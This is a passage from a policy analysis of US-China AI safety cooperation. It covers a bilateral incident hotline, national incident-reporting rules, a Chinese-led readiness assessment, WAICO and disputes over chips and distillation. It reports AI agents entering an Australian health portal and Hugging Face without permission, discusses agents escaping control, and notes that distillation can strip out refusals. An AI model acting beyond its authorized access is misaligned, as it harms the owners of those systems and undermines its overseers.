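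Yang says that, by several accounts, the channel in September was just an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical body behind it. Neither man could judge whether an agent had stopped or merely gone quiet. Triolo recommends dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions. He adds that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents, since officials can't pass on what they don't know. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the plan lacks a role for companies.

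**Secrecy.** A useful warning may include the flaw that an agent exploited, which a spy would also want to know. It may also reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect such information. A country could send its warning in two parts, at first saying only that an agent was in the other country's network, where it had connected from, and that its operator was shutting it down. It could send the technical explanation after engineers had repaired the flaw.

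Distrust can make an emergency line between governments useless, because one side may choose not to answer. In 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Even if someone answers, the other country may not believe the message. A country that had deliberately attacked a power grid could also claim that an agent had escaped. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would reassure the other after an agent entered sensitive infrastructure. Evidence that the recipient can check would help most, such as the addresses from which the agent connected, or shutting the agent down at an agreed minute.

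Commercial rivalry adds to the suspicion. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, which China denied. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The rivalry doesn't rule out a channel for reporting accidents, since each country would gain from hearing about the other's.

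### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal without permission. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Rules elsewhere would have required a faster report, but they count the deadline from different starting points. The last column assumes that the reporting period began on 31 August, the latest date that fits the known facts and therefore the most favorable to OpenAI.

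| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | A government to the WHO | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours | Officials receive a report, then finish assessing it | 3 September |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | The operator of the affected network to regulators | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The operator learns of an incident in the top three of four grades | 31 August |
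| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | The model's developer to the EU's AI Office | 5 days, or 2 if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | The developer learns that its model was involved | 5 September |
| California | The developer to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | 15 September |
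| New York, from January 2027 | The developer to the state | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or has good reason to believe it happened | 3 September |

OpenAI's report would have been late under every rule except California's. Even there it would have been late if OpenAI had learned of the intrusion before 26 August.

The details of these rules weaken this comparison. California requires reporting a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the law probably wouldn't cover an intrusion that hurt nobody. China's four-hour deadline would have applied to the portal's own staff, so if they hadn't noticed the agent, it would have started only when OpenAI told Canberra. The health regulations require governments to report, so a company could keep an incident secret for weeks without breaking them.

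A bigger problem is that all the reporting deadlines start only when somebody discovers the incident. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. Requirements to record what agents do and review the records promptly would have helped more. China's guide for generative AI incidents, though voluntary, already recommends real-time monitoring.

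The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows the same weakness. According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers. An incident channel should accept a message as limited as "something is attacking us and we think it's an AI agent", so that the other country can ask its developers to check their records.

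None of the rules in the table would have required the developer to tell the affected country. If the portal had been in Guangzhou, OpenAI might have reported to California, whose emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. Someone in Washington would then have had to work out whom to contact in Beijing. If Chinese investigators had spotted the agent first, they would have seen an unexplained intrusion into a government health system from an American network. To explain it to them within hours, the US contact office would need to know whom to call in Beijing and whom it could reach at OpenAI at any hour.

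## How prepared countries are: a Chinese-led assessment

Few governments seem to have reliable ways to learn of AI incidents at home, which they would need before they could warn other countries. A November 2026 report by the World Internet Conference (WIC) assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI, and found stable arrangements for reporting incidents in only six. The international mechanisms the WIC proposes would mostly connect national ones, many of which don't exist yet.

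### How the researchers graded a country

The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones (including China) and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The writing group divided readiness into six dimensions, which break down into 22 secondary indicators and then 130 yes-or-no questions, called tertiary indicators. One question is whether a regulator has suspended or restricted an AI system since 2024.

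The researchers based their answers on public documents, mainly laws, official notices and membership lists, and used news reports only as leads. Laws and institutions counted only if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as penalties or exercises counted only if they took place between January 2024 and that date. A general cybersecurity law didn't count unless it mentioned AI. EU law counted for France, Germany and Italy, and state laws could count for the United States.

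The answers determine a tier, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. The researchers don't add up points. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. These are the conditions for incident reporting:

| Tier | What the researchers must find |
|---|---|
| S | An official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, arrangements for passing the information on, and a published record of a specific incident that officials received or handled. Also either coverage of near misses or an official response to a case in a public incident database. |
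| A | The channel, the legal duty and the published record |
| B | Any one of the channel, the duty and the arrangements for passing information on; or both a published record and an official response |
| C | A published record or an official response |
| D | None of these |

A country with a hotline and a legal duty but no published case gets a B, and it moves up to A when a regulator publishes one. The researchers call S and A together "relatively stable arrangements", which is generous because a system rated A may have handled only one incident. The indicator's name also includes the sharing of near misses, but a country can reach even tier S without covering them, so some of the six countries with good marks may not collect them.

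### The results

| Dimension | Assessments in tier S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 49 of 96 (51%) | Setting and updating standards: 16 countries | Government's own AI governance, funding and oversight: 7 |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 32 of 72 (44%) | Identifying and tracking risks: 16 | Registering and auditing AI systems: 6 |
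| Coordination and capacity building | 39 of 96 (41%) | Taking part in international bodies: 14 | Cross-border notice and joint exercises: 7 |
| Verification and compliance | 26 of 72 (36%) | Disclosure and safety commitments: 10 | Incident reporting: 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 33 of 96 (34%) | Safety research: 11 | Deployment controls: 5 |
| Accountability | 26 of 96 (27%) | Rules for AI agents: about 8 | Data, supply chains and open-source models: 5 |

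The percentages are shares of assessments that reached tier S or A, so 44 per cent for monitoring doesn't mean that 44 per cent of countries are ready. Monitoring has three indicators, each assessed for 24 countries, which makes 72 assessments. Sixteen countries reached tier S or A for tracking risks, six for registering and auditing AI systems, and about ten for emergency response. That makes 32 out of 72, or 44 per cent. The same calculation across all six dimensions gives 205 out of 528, or 39 per cent.

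The ranking of the dimensions depends on which indicators the writing group included. Without registration and auditing, monitoring would score 54 per cent (26 out of 48) and rank above institutions.

The results also depend on how hard the conditions are to meet. To reach tier A for standards, a country needs national AI standards, which it may copy word for word from international ones. It also needs a participating seat on the international standards committee for AI and one further item, such as a published work plan. Tier A for taking part in international bodies requires the same seat, so one membership helps a country in two of the three strongest areas. By contrast, one accountability indicator requires both a ruling on a foreign AI provider and a joint investigation or similar cooperation with another country, and a well-prepared country might never have had a reason for either.

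The figure for deployment controls, the five-country result, has the same difficulty. A country can reach tier A only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong powers and no occasion to use them gets a B at best. But the researchers count decisions by data-protection and consumer agencies, so blocking a chatbot that mishandled personal data could meet the requirement. That would show that the government can act against an AI company, but it would provide very little evidence about whether anyone would notice a model that helped with biological weapons.

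Cross-border notification is a better measure. To be in the top tiers, as seven countries are, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and must have either agreed to share AI risk information or issued joint warnings with foreign agencies. The incident channel between China and the United States was set up too late to count. Even if it had been set up earlier, it would have met only the agreement requirement, and tier A would still have required an exercise.

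Five countries reached the top tiers for data, supply chains and open-source models. A country with security requirements for AI procurement can reach those tiers without any rule on open models, so fewer than five may have rules for open-weight releases.

High-income countries scored well ahead overall. The upper-middle-income group and the three poorer countries had similar scores, although the poorer ones were weaker on technical safety and accountability. One of those three is India, which has a large software industry, so the group's scores don't show how prepared poor countries are in general.

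### What the study leaves out

The researchers required some evidence of action as well as rules, which makes the study better than a count of laws, but they didn't test whether the action worked. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies, shows how large the gap between rules and results can be. Its reviewers treat the EU as a leader in safety regulation, and France benefits from the EU's rules in the WIC assessment. Yet Mistral of France, the top European developer, came last in the index and was one of three companies with failing grades.

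A country can get a yes even if its coverage is thin. One question is whether an emergency plan or response procedure covers AI. China could get a yes for TC260's guide to generative AI incidents, which doesn't cover loss of control. None of the 130 questions is about whether a government or developer has set a capability threshold, though the WIC recommends such thresholds elsewhere in the report, and none mentions biological or chemical weapons. These are large omissions for a study of frontier AI. Many of the questions are about AI in general, such as those on training for civil servants or public education.

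Relying on public documents also favors countries that publish more. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a country that holds an exercise in secret gets the same answer as one that holds none. Several questions cover what domestic companies or laboratories have released, including safety tests of particular models. A country that imports all its AI is at a disadvantage on these questions, although its hospitals may need an emergency plan as much as those in countries that develop their own.

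All eleven members of the writing group work for Chinese institutions or for the WIC, although one of the programme's two leaders is at Cambridge and some outside contributors are foreign. China is one of the countries assessed, so the group has an interest in the result.

Any bias would probably enter through the choice of questions. Countries earn credit for requiring companies to file an AI service with the state before launch, which suits China. They also earn credit for requiring a safety assessment before release, whether it covers dangerous biology or forbidden opinions. None of the questions cover protection for employees who report their own company. But other questions suit Western countries better, such as whether the government explained how it dealt with public comments, or whether the country takes part in the joint tests run by the network of AI safety institutes, which doesn't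 include China.

The researchers recorded the document, date and web address behind each of the study's 3,120 answers, which cover 130 questions for each of 24 countries. Publishing all the answers would let outsiders find mistakes, and would do more for the study's credibility than adding foreign names to the list of contributors.

The group also declined to rank countries or give them total scores, and lists them alphabetically within each income group. It says that the sample isn't a judgement on any country's capacity. Avoiding a ranking is sensible given how much the tiers depend on their conditions, and it also means the WIC doesn't have to say where China placed. Readers could still count each country's S and A grades.

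### The Global Index for AI Safety

In February 2025 Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) published the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which gave 40 countries scores out of 100. The index was produced in Beijing. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence holds the copyright, and the other institutes behind it include Beijing-AISI and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both of which Zeng directs. A national science programme and the city of Beijing funded it. Six of its eleven authors later joined the WIC's 2026 writing group. The index is an offshoot of a broader one that began with 14 countries in February 2024 (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, 2025).

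The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. Scores then fall steeply, to 40.2 for the Netherlands in twelfth place and 27.9 for Argentina in thirteenth. The last 28 countries are within about 12 points of each other, so their order means little.

The score has six parts: each country's exposure to cyber risks and AI incidents, its institutions, its laws and policies, its research, its international participation, and its planning for existential risk. No country got any credit for the last part, because the researchers found no existential risk strategy in any of the 40 countries. For participation, they counted how many of ten events and statements each country had attended or signed. Three of the ten were IDAIS meetings, at which Chinese scientists were prominent. China had seven of the ten, and the United States had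 all ten.

Two entries show how fragile such a ranking is. Argentina, which took part in none of the ten, did better than Italy, Spain and Sweden. A unit of its security ministry that uses AI to fight crime was counted as its AI safety institution. (The Spanish *seguridad*, like the Chinese *anquan*, means both safety and security.) The list of national laws leaves out the EU's AI Act, so it shows no AI safety law for France, whereas the 2026 study credits France with the Act. France could appear to have made great progress between the two studies just because the researchers changed this rule.

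The *Global Index for AI Safety* helps clarify the WIC's incident figures. It gives yearly totals from the OECD monitor of 441 in 2019, 376 in 2020, 405 in 2021, 366 in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024, with data up to October. Because these totals sometimes fall, they can't be cumulative, so the figure of more than 7,900 in the WIC's 2025 report must be a count for 2024 alone. That makes it harder to explain why the WIC's 2026 report gives only about 2,700 for the same year from the same monitor. The OECD may have changed how it identifies incidents or groups news articles about them. Whatever the reason, the 2026 researchers were right to leave out these counts, which the index used to lower countries' scores.

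Of the 24 countries in the 2026 study, 21 were also in the index, including 11 of its top 12. The sample leans towards countries that were already better prepared, so a worldwide figure would probably be lower than 39 per cent.

### Other measurements

The two Chinese-led studies share so many authors that they can't independently confirm each other. The nearest independent comparison is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and whose second edition came out in July 2026. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, reports that more than 150 researchers around the world gathered and checked the evidence. According to the center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions, enforcement tools and transparency mechanisms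 that should back them up.

This agrees with the WIC's broad finding that institutions are ahead of verification and accountability. But the Global Index on Responsible AI is about human rights, so it can't be used to check how many countries can control the deployment of a dangerous model or warn each other about one. In its ranking of countries, Jordan came 49th with 40.46 points out of 100, according to Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*.

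The WIC is reluctant to rank countries, but Fudan University's governance centre released an index at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that put China second to the United States, as described in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Such rankings often disagree, so a country's position depends heavily on who compiles them. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026) puts the average correlation between major AI readiness and governance rankings at only 33 to 47 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean that they matched.

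*The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), is instead a tool that governments use to assess themselves. Officials know about plans and exercises that outside researchers cannot find, but they also have a reason to rate their own departments generously. Governments could combine the two methods by answering the WIC's questions about incident reporting themselves and letting another country's experts inspect the evidence.

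## Who should run the system, and on what terms

Chinese authors disagree about who should organise joint tests and hear complaints when one government accuses another of hiding an incident. Some favour the United Nations, while others would begin with an understanding between Beijing and Washington. Meanwhile, the Chinese government has founded its own international organisation in Shanghai. Most authors make it a condition of any of these arrangements that safety rules must not hold back development.

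### A platform under the United Nations

In its 2025 report, the World Internet Conference (WIC) favours the UN because nearly every government belongs to it and because UN bodies already do some of the work. UNESCO writes ethical norms, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) handles technical standards, and the Human Rights Council deals with privacy. The WIC proposes first linking their agendas through the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital policy. Later, the General Assembly would mandate a permanent platform built around the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The platform could set standards and would have some power to oversee how countries apply them.

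Such a mandate would bring legitimacy but little power, because the Assembly can only recommend these rules to governments. The WIC expects international conventions to create binding duties over time, but each convention would bind only the countries that ratify it.

The WIC admires the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for combining inspections with technical help. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspectors and can get help with nuclear power and medicine. But the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including China and the United States, let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency built the same way would inspect the countries with the least advanced AI and mostly leave alone the two that build the best models, a problem the WIC doesn't discuss.

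It also mentions a less strict nuclear arrangement, which would be easier to copy. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their own power plants every three years and answer each other's questions. China and the United States both take part. Nobody can punish a country for a bad report, but its officials have to defend the report to foreign engineers.

The WIC borrows the idea of binding arbitration from the World Trade Organization (WTO), but would open it to governments, companies, research institutions and the public, whereas only WTO members can bring a case there. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now leave the ruling unresolved by appealing it. An AI tribunal would be just as vulnerable if one large country could stop it from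 working.

US opposition is a bigger obstacle to the UN plan than the design of a tribunal. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Five months later the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The UN can agree on general principles quite quickly. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Agreeing on binding duties takes much longer, as the WIC concedes.

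### Zheng Lefeng's route through Washington

Zheng Lefeng of CISS, writing with Chan and colleagues, would start with China and the United States, which have most of the advanced models. The two governments would revive their dialogue and focus it on non-state actors, then agree on red lines for AI and promote them in regional and global forums. Finally, they would take the subject to the UN.

The UN stage would use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting. The General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. Zheng wants both to take up misuse by non-state actors, and the UN to connect AI with its counterterrorism work. He thinks rules between two countries can't prevent safety arbitrage.

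Beijing and Washington have since taken roughly the first of these steps by announcing a dialogue and incident channel in September 2026. They have not agreed on red lines for civilian AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about in much the same way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained for changes, including stronger promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. India still refused to sign, and China, which condemned the treaty at the time, joined only in 1992.

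If the AI talks went the same way, the two powers could write a first draft, but other countries would ask for something in return, most obviously access to models and computing power.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

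*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the popular technology site Supercar Blondie, lists all 29 countries in the organization. Twelve are in Asia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America and three in Europe (Belarus, Russia and Serbia). Only five have their own seats in the G20 (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa), and none belongs to the OECD. No G7 or EU country signed, as The Business Times' *Waico* points out.

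Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

China was the first country to ratify the World AI Cooperation Agreement, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Nine days later Russia's government accepted the agreement, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it is unclear whether the organisation legally exists yet.

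The *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Klerk says WAICO plans to exchange experience and technology, align national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI in industry and medicine. Neither account mentions inspections, penalties or a duty to report incidents, so WAICO sounds more like a development agency than an IAEA for AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping also presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South".

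WAICO fits awkwardly with the UN plan. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system and links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards. Chinese officials still call the UN the "main channel" and their organisation a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

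The WIC mentioned the WAICO proposal once in 2025, as a Chinese contribution to global governance, and its description of the UN platform gives WAICO no role. WAICO and the UN platform would both write standards and train officials, and a country with few AI specialists, such as Lesotho, may struggle to send competent people to both.

### Does WAICO serve Chinese influence?

China hosts WAICO and is the depositary of its treaty, meaning that it keeps the treaty and records who joins. These roles are weak evidence that China controls the organization. The United States hosts the UN and is the depositary of the UN Charter and the NATO treaty, but it does not control the General Assembly. China's influence will depend much more on the voting rules, the budget and the choice of staff.

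WAICO's membership is better evidence for the critics. Among the first 29 signatories, only China has companies that build models near the frontier. A small ministry that needs advice on testing a hospital chatbot would probably get it from Chinese engineers, using Chinese tests. According to the headline of The Business Times commentary, WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without having official authority. If several health ministries bought systems based on such advice, Chinese standards could spread without any treaty requiring them.

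For those ministries this might still be an improvement, since many have no testing programme. Members also don't have to choose sides. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed both the 2023 Bletchley declaration and the Shanghai agreement.

India was not among the first signatories of the WAICO agreement. It was also missing from a 2025 statement on AI by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, although it is a member. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine countries behind that statement, and all nine have since signed the WAICO agreement. Without India, WAICO has a weaker claim to speak for the Global South.

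WAICO's membership could be useful for investigating AI crime. Western police have struggled for years to get Russian help against hackers based in Russia. If WAICO gave its members common procedures for investigations, it might reach some places that a Western arrangement can't. But investigating crime isn't among the functions that Beijing and Moscow have announced.

### Forums that Western governments lead

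The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD publishes companies' own reports on how they follow the code. China is not a member of the G7, but a Chinese company could adopt the code.

The AI summits have been more open. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and three Chinese firms joined the company commitments from the next summit, in Seoul. In February 2025 China also signed the Paris summit statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

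The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has produced the only binding treaty of the three. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), the treaty aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its preamble refers to cooperation with other states "that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024). A country that didn't help negotiate the treaty can join only by invitation, which requires the unanimous agreement of the existing parties. China would have little chance of an invitation, even if it wanted one.

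| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| UN platform proposed by the WIC | Potentially every UN member | Nothing binding until countries ratify conventions |
| Zheng's route | China and the United States, then others | Whatever the two agree and others accept |
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Its announced functions are cooperation and assistance |
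| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments and companies that volunteer | A voluntary code |
| AI summits | Countries and companies that the host invites | Voluntary declarations and company commitments |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other countries that accept its values | Legal duties for countries that ratify, with some choice about how to cover companies |

The WIC criticises this landscape using figures from a UN advisory body. In 2024 the body looked at seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

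The choice of initiatives explains part of the figure. One of the seven was a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. Others came from the G20 and the OECD, which most countries can't join. The 118 is more informative, because the sample also included the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and a host can invite anyone. The count doesn't show that taking part would have helped, since a country gains very little by signing a declaration it didn't write.

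The same figure is also a reason for Western governments to take WAICO seriously. Its founding members in Shanghai included Laos, Lesotho and Zambia, which had no place at the Bletchley summit.

### Companies and scientists

Qi Haotian criticizes limiting membership to states because it leaves out the firms that build the models. He argues that promises between governments can't be enough because models, data, engineers and cloud services cross borders. He says companies, research institutions and international bodies also have to take part.

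The Western forums have an advantage here because the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments address developers directly, although many developers have been slow to keep the commitments. The WIC wants companies to disclose how their systems work and accept audits, but it also worries that large technology firms could capture the regulators. One possible compromise is the ITU's model, in which companies and universities can join and take part in technical work, but only governments vote on treaties.

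Sixteen Chinese science and technology organisations have also asked for a role in global AI governance, in a joint initiative coordinated by the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association. According to CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative*, they call for openness, fairness, inclusiveness and effectiveness, as well as risk prevention, exchange of knowledge and wider participation in setting standards. They say scientific organisations can contribute through research and standards work.

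Two of the experts involved, Liang Zheng and Cui Yong, were more specific. Liang said that governance was falling behind the technology and that unequal capabilities made coordination harder. Cui asked who is responsible when an AI agent makes a decision, and mentioned criminal uses of AI and cross-border data flows. The initiative is easy to support because it requires nobody to give anything up. Its practical value would come from the sixteen organisations' own networks, for example if engineers who already meet in standards committees compared their methods for testing agents.

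### Safety rules that don't hold back development

Chinese authors usually defend the development condition on grounds of fairness, but Qi also makes a safety argument. Many developing countries suffer from AI-enabled disinformation and cybercrime and lack the regulators and police to respond. A small malicious group can do a lot of damage there, and the effects can spread to neighbouring countries. Helping such a country train investigators therefore protects everyone, including the bank in the earlier hypothetical case, whose robbers Chinese and American police could not reach.

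On this view, rules that keep technology away from poor countries are unfair and leave the weakest places unprotected. Qi therefore wants technical assistance alongside narrow rules against misuse. The argument is strong for police training, secure software and testing skills, but weaker for the most capable models, because a country can build up its police force without access to a model that designs cyberattacks.

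The WIC complains that rich countries have 75 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, while Africa has less than one per cent. It adds that, relative to income per person, the chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich ones. It proposes development funds, special bonds, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets.

Its figures for private investment in AI in 2024 are ten times too small. It gives $10.91 billion for the United States and $930 million for China, but Stanford's AI Index, which it cites, gives $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion. The ratio of nearly twelve to one is right.

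The WIC also wants each country's duties to depend on its level of development, technical capacity and existing institutions. Countries with leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and affected countries would have a right to supervise them. Climate agreements and WTO rules already treat rich and poor countries differently.

It is unclear what China's own duties would be. Its income per person would place it between rich and poor countries, but its companies build some of the best models. If duties depended on technical capacity, China's would be nearly the same as those of the United States. Beijing has already moved in this direction on trade. In September 2025 Li Qiang said that China would no longer seek new special treatment as a developing country in WTO negotiations. A similar statement on frontier AI would make the Chinese case for differentiated duties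 more convincing.

### The objection to chip controls

The development argument is aimed mainly at American controls on advanced chips. Xi criticised them in his Shanghai speech in July 2026 and said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than one country's solo, according to the Italian newspaper La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far.

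Harvey Dzodin of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, takes the same view. In *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), he objects to Washington's plan to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and standards while tightening controls on adversaries. He expects this to split markets, force countries to choose sides and weaken common safeguards. As an alternative, he points to CERN, the European physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954 and that its members run by consensus.

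CERN is a good model for shared research but doesn't regulate anyone. Politics also affects who it works with, and in 2024 it ended its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus because of the war in Ukraine.

The WIC says that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, but it also lists restrictions on chips among the causes of the gap between rich and poor countries. These claims are difficult to reconcile, though both could be true if the controls raised prices for weak buyers while rich or well-connected ones found ways around them. But the WIC's own evidence on Africa is mostly about what countries can afford, and Ethiopia would still be short of chips if Washington lifted every restriction.

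China has a more direct interest in chip export controls than Ethiopia does, because the strictest limits apply to Chinese buyers. China restricts exports too, including the rare earths that manufacturers need for advanced electronics. The objection is a reasonable negotiating position, but the poorest countries shouldn't expect much from a chip deal between Beijing and Washington.

Some Americans who want safety cooperation also support the chip controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower frontier development. According to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, he wanted to keep the controls to slow China, but also wrote that pacing AI globally would require Chinese cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition"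 would disrupt global governance.

Amodei's position would require a lot of Beijing, which would have to accept a disadvantage and then help enforce a shared limit on the pace of AI development. His critics' position has a problem too, because if the United States lifted the controls first, it would lose its main source of pressure before knowing whether China would agree to anything.

### The quarrel over copied models

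The six Chinese companies that US agencies accused in September 2026 of copying allegedly used distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using the technique to build a competitor.

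In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. American officials describe the practice as "aggressive, malicious", and Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News.

The dispute affects the design of any international testing scheme because testers looking for dangerous abilities send a model thousands of difficult questions and keep the answers, as companies do when copying a model. An American company that suspects its Chinese rivals of copying will hesitate to give a Chinese laboratory that kind of access, even for a safety test. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their models in China.

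Distillation may also weaken safeguards, because the copying company chooses which answers to train on and could leave out the refusals. Both governments therefore have a safety reason to discuss distillation, although Washington has so far treated it mainly as theft.

A laboratory in a third country that both sides accept, such as Singapore, could partly solve the testing problem by asking the questions and publishing only the scores. It would have to convince the companies that it kept the answers secret.

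### Western support for limited cooperation

Several Western specialists think modest agreements are possible despite these quarrels. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but was unnecessary for now. She thought Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

Dylan Welch makes a similar argument in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. He expected little from the September summit because the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models, and their recent talks had mostly been frustrating. He still thought it was worth building channels before the risks became harder to ignore. The two governments then announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel, which is about as much as he had hoped for.

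People close to Beijing have used similar language. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Neither he nor Welch made dialogue depend on settling the chip dispute first. Loud official complaints about chips didn't prevent the September agreement.

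### Where Chinese authors disagree

The first disagreement is about whether to start with bilateral agreements. Zheng wants China and the United States to reach an understanding first, as a catalyst for wider rules. The WIC is suspicious of this approach, and says that bilateral agreements and regional blocs have weakened the openness of international rules. This criticism, if applied consistently, would count against the incident channel, and perhaps against WAICO as well.

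A Chinese commentary summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* takes a third position, describing two diverging paths, one led by China through WAICO and open models, the other led by the United States through export controls. Anyone who holds this view has little reason to want joint leadership with Washington. The Chinese government has avoided choosing between leading its own path and working with Washington by founding WAICO in July and agreeing to the channel with Trump in September.

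The WIC also gives much more weight to loss of control than Zheng does. Its first recommendation on major risks is to build an international consensus on preventing AI from escaping human control, because it treats such an escape as a possible threat to human survival. Zheng writes mainly about terrorists, hackers and criminals. Qi also focuses on deliberate misuse, and the sixteen organisations list risks from advanced AI and agents alongside more ordinary problems such as privacy.

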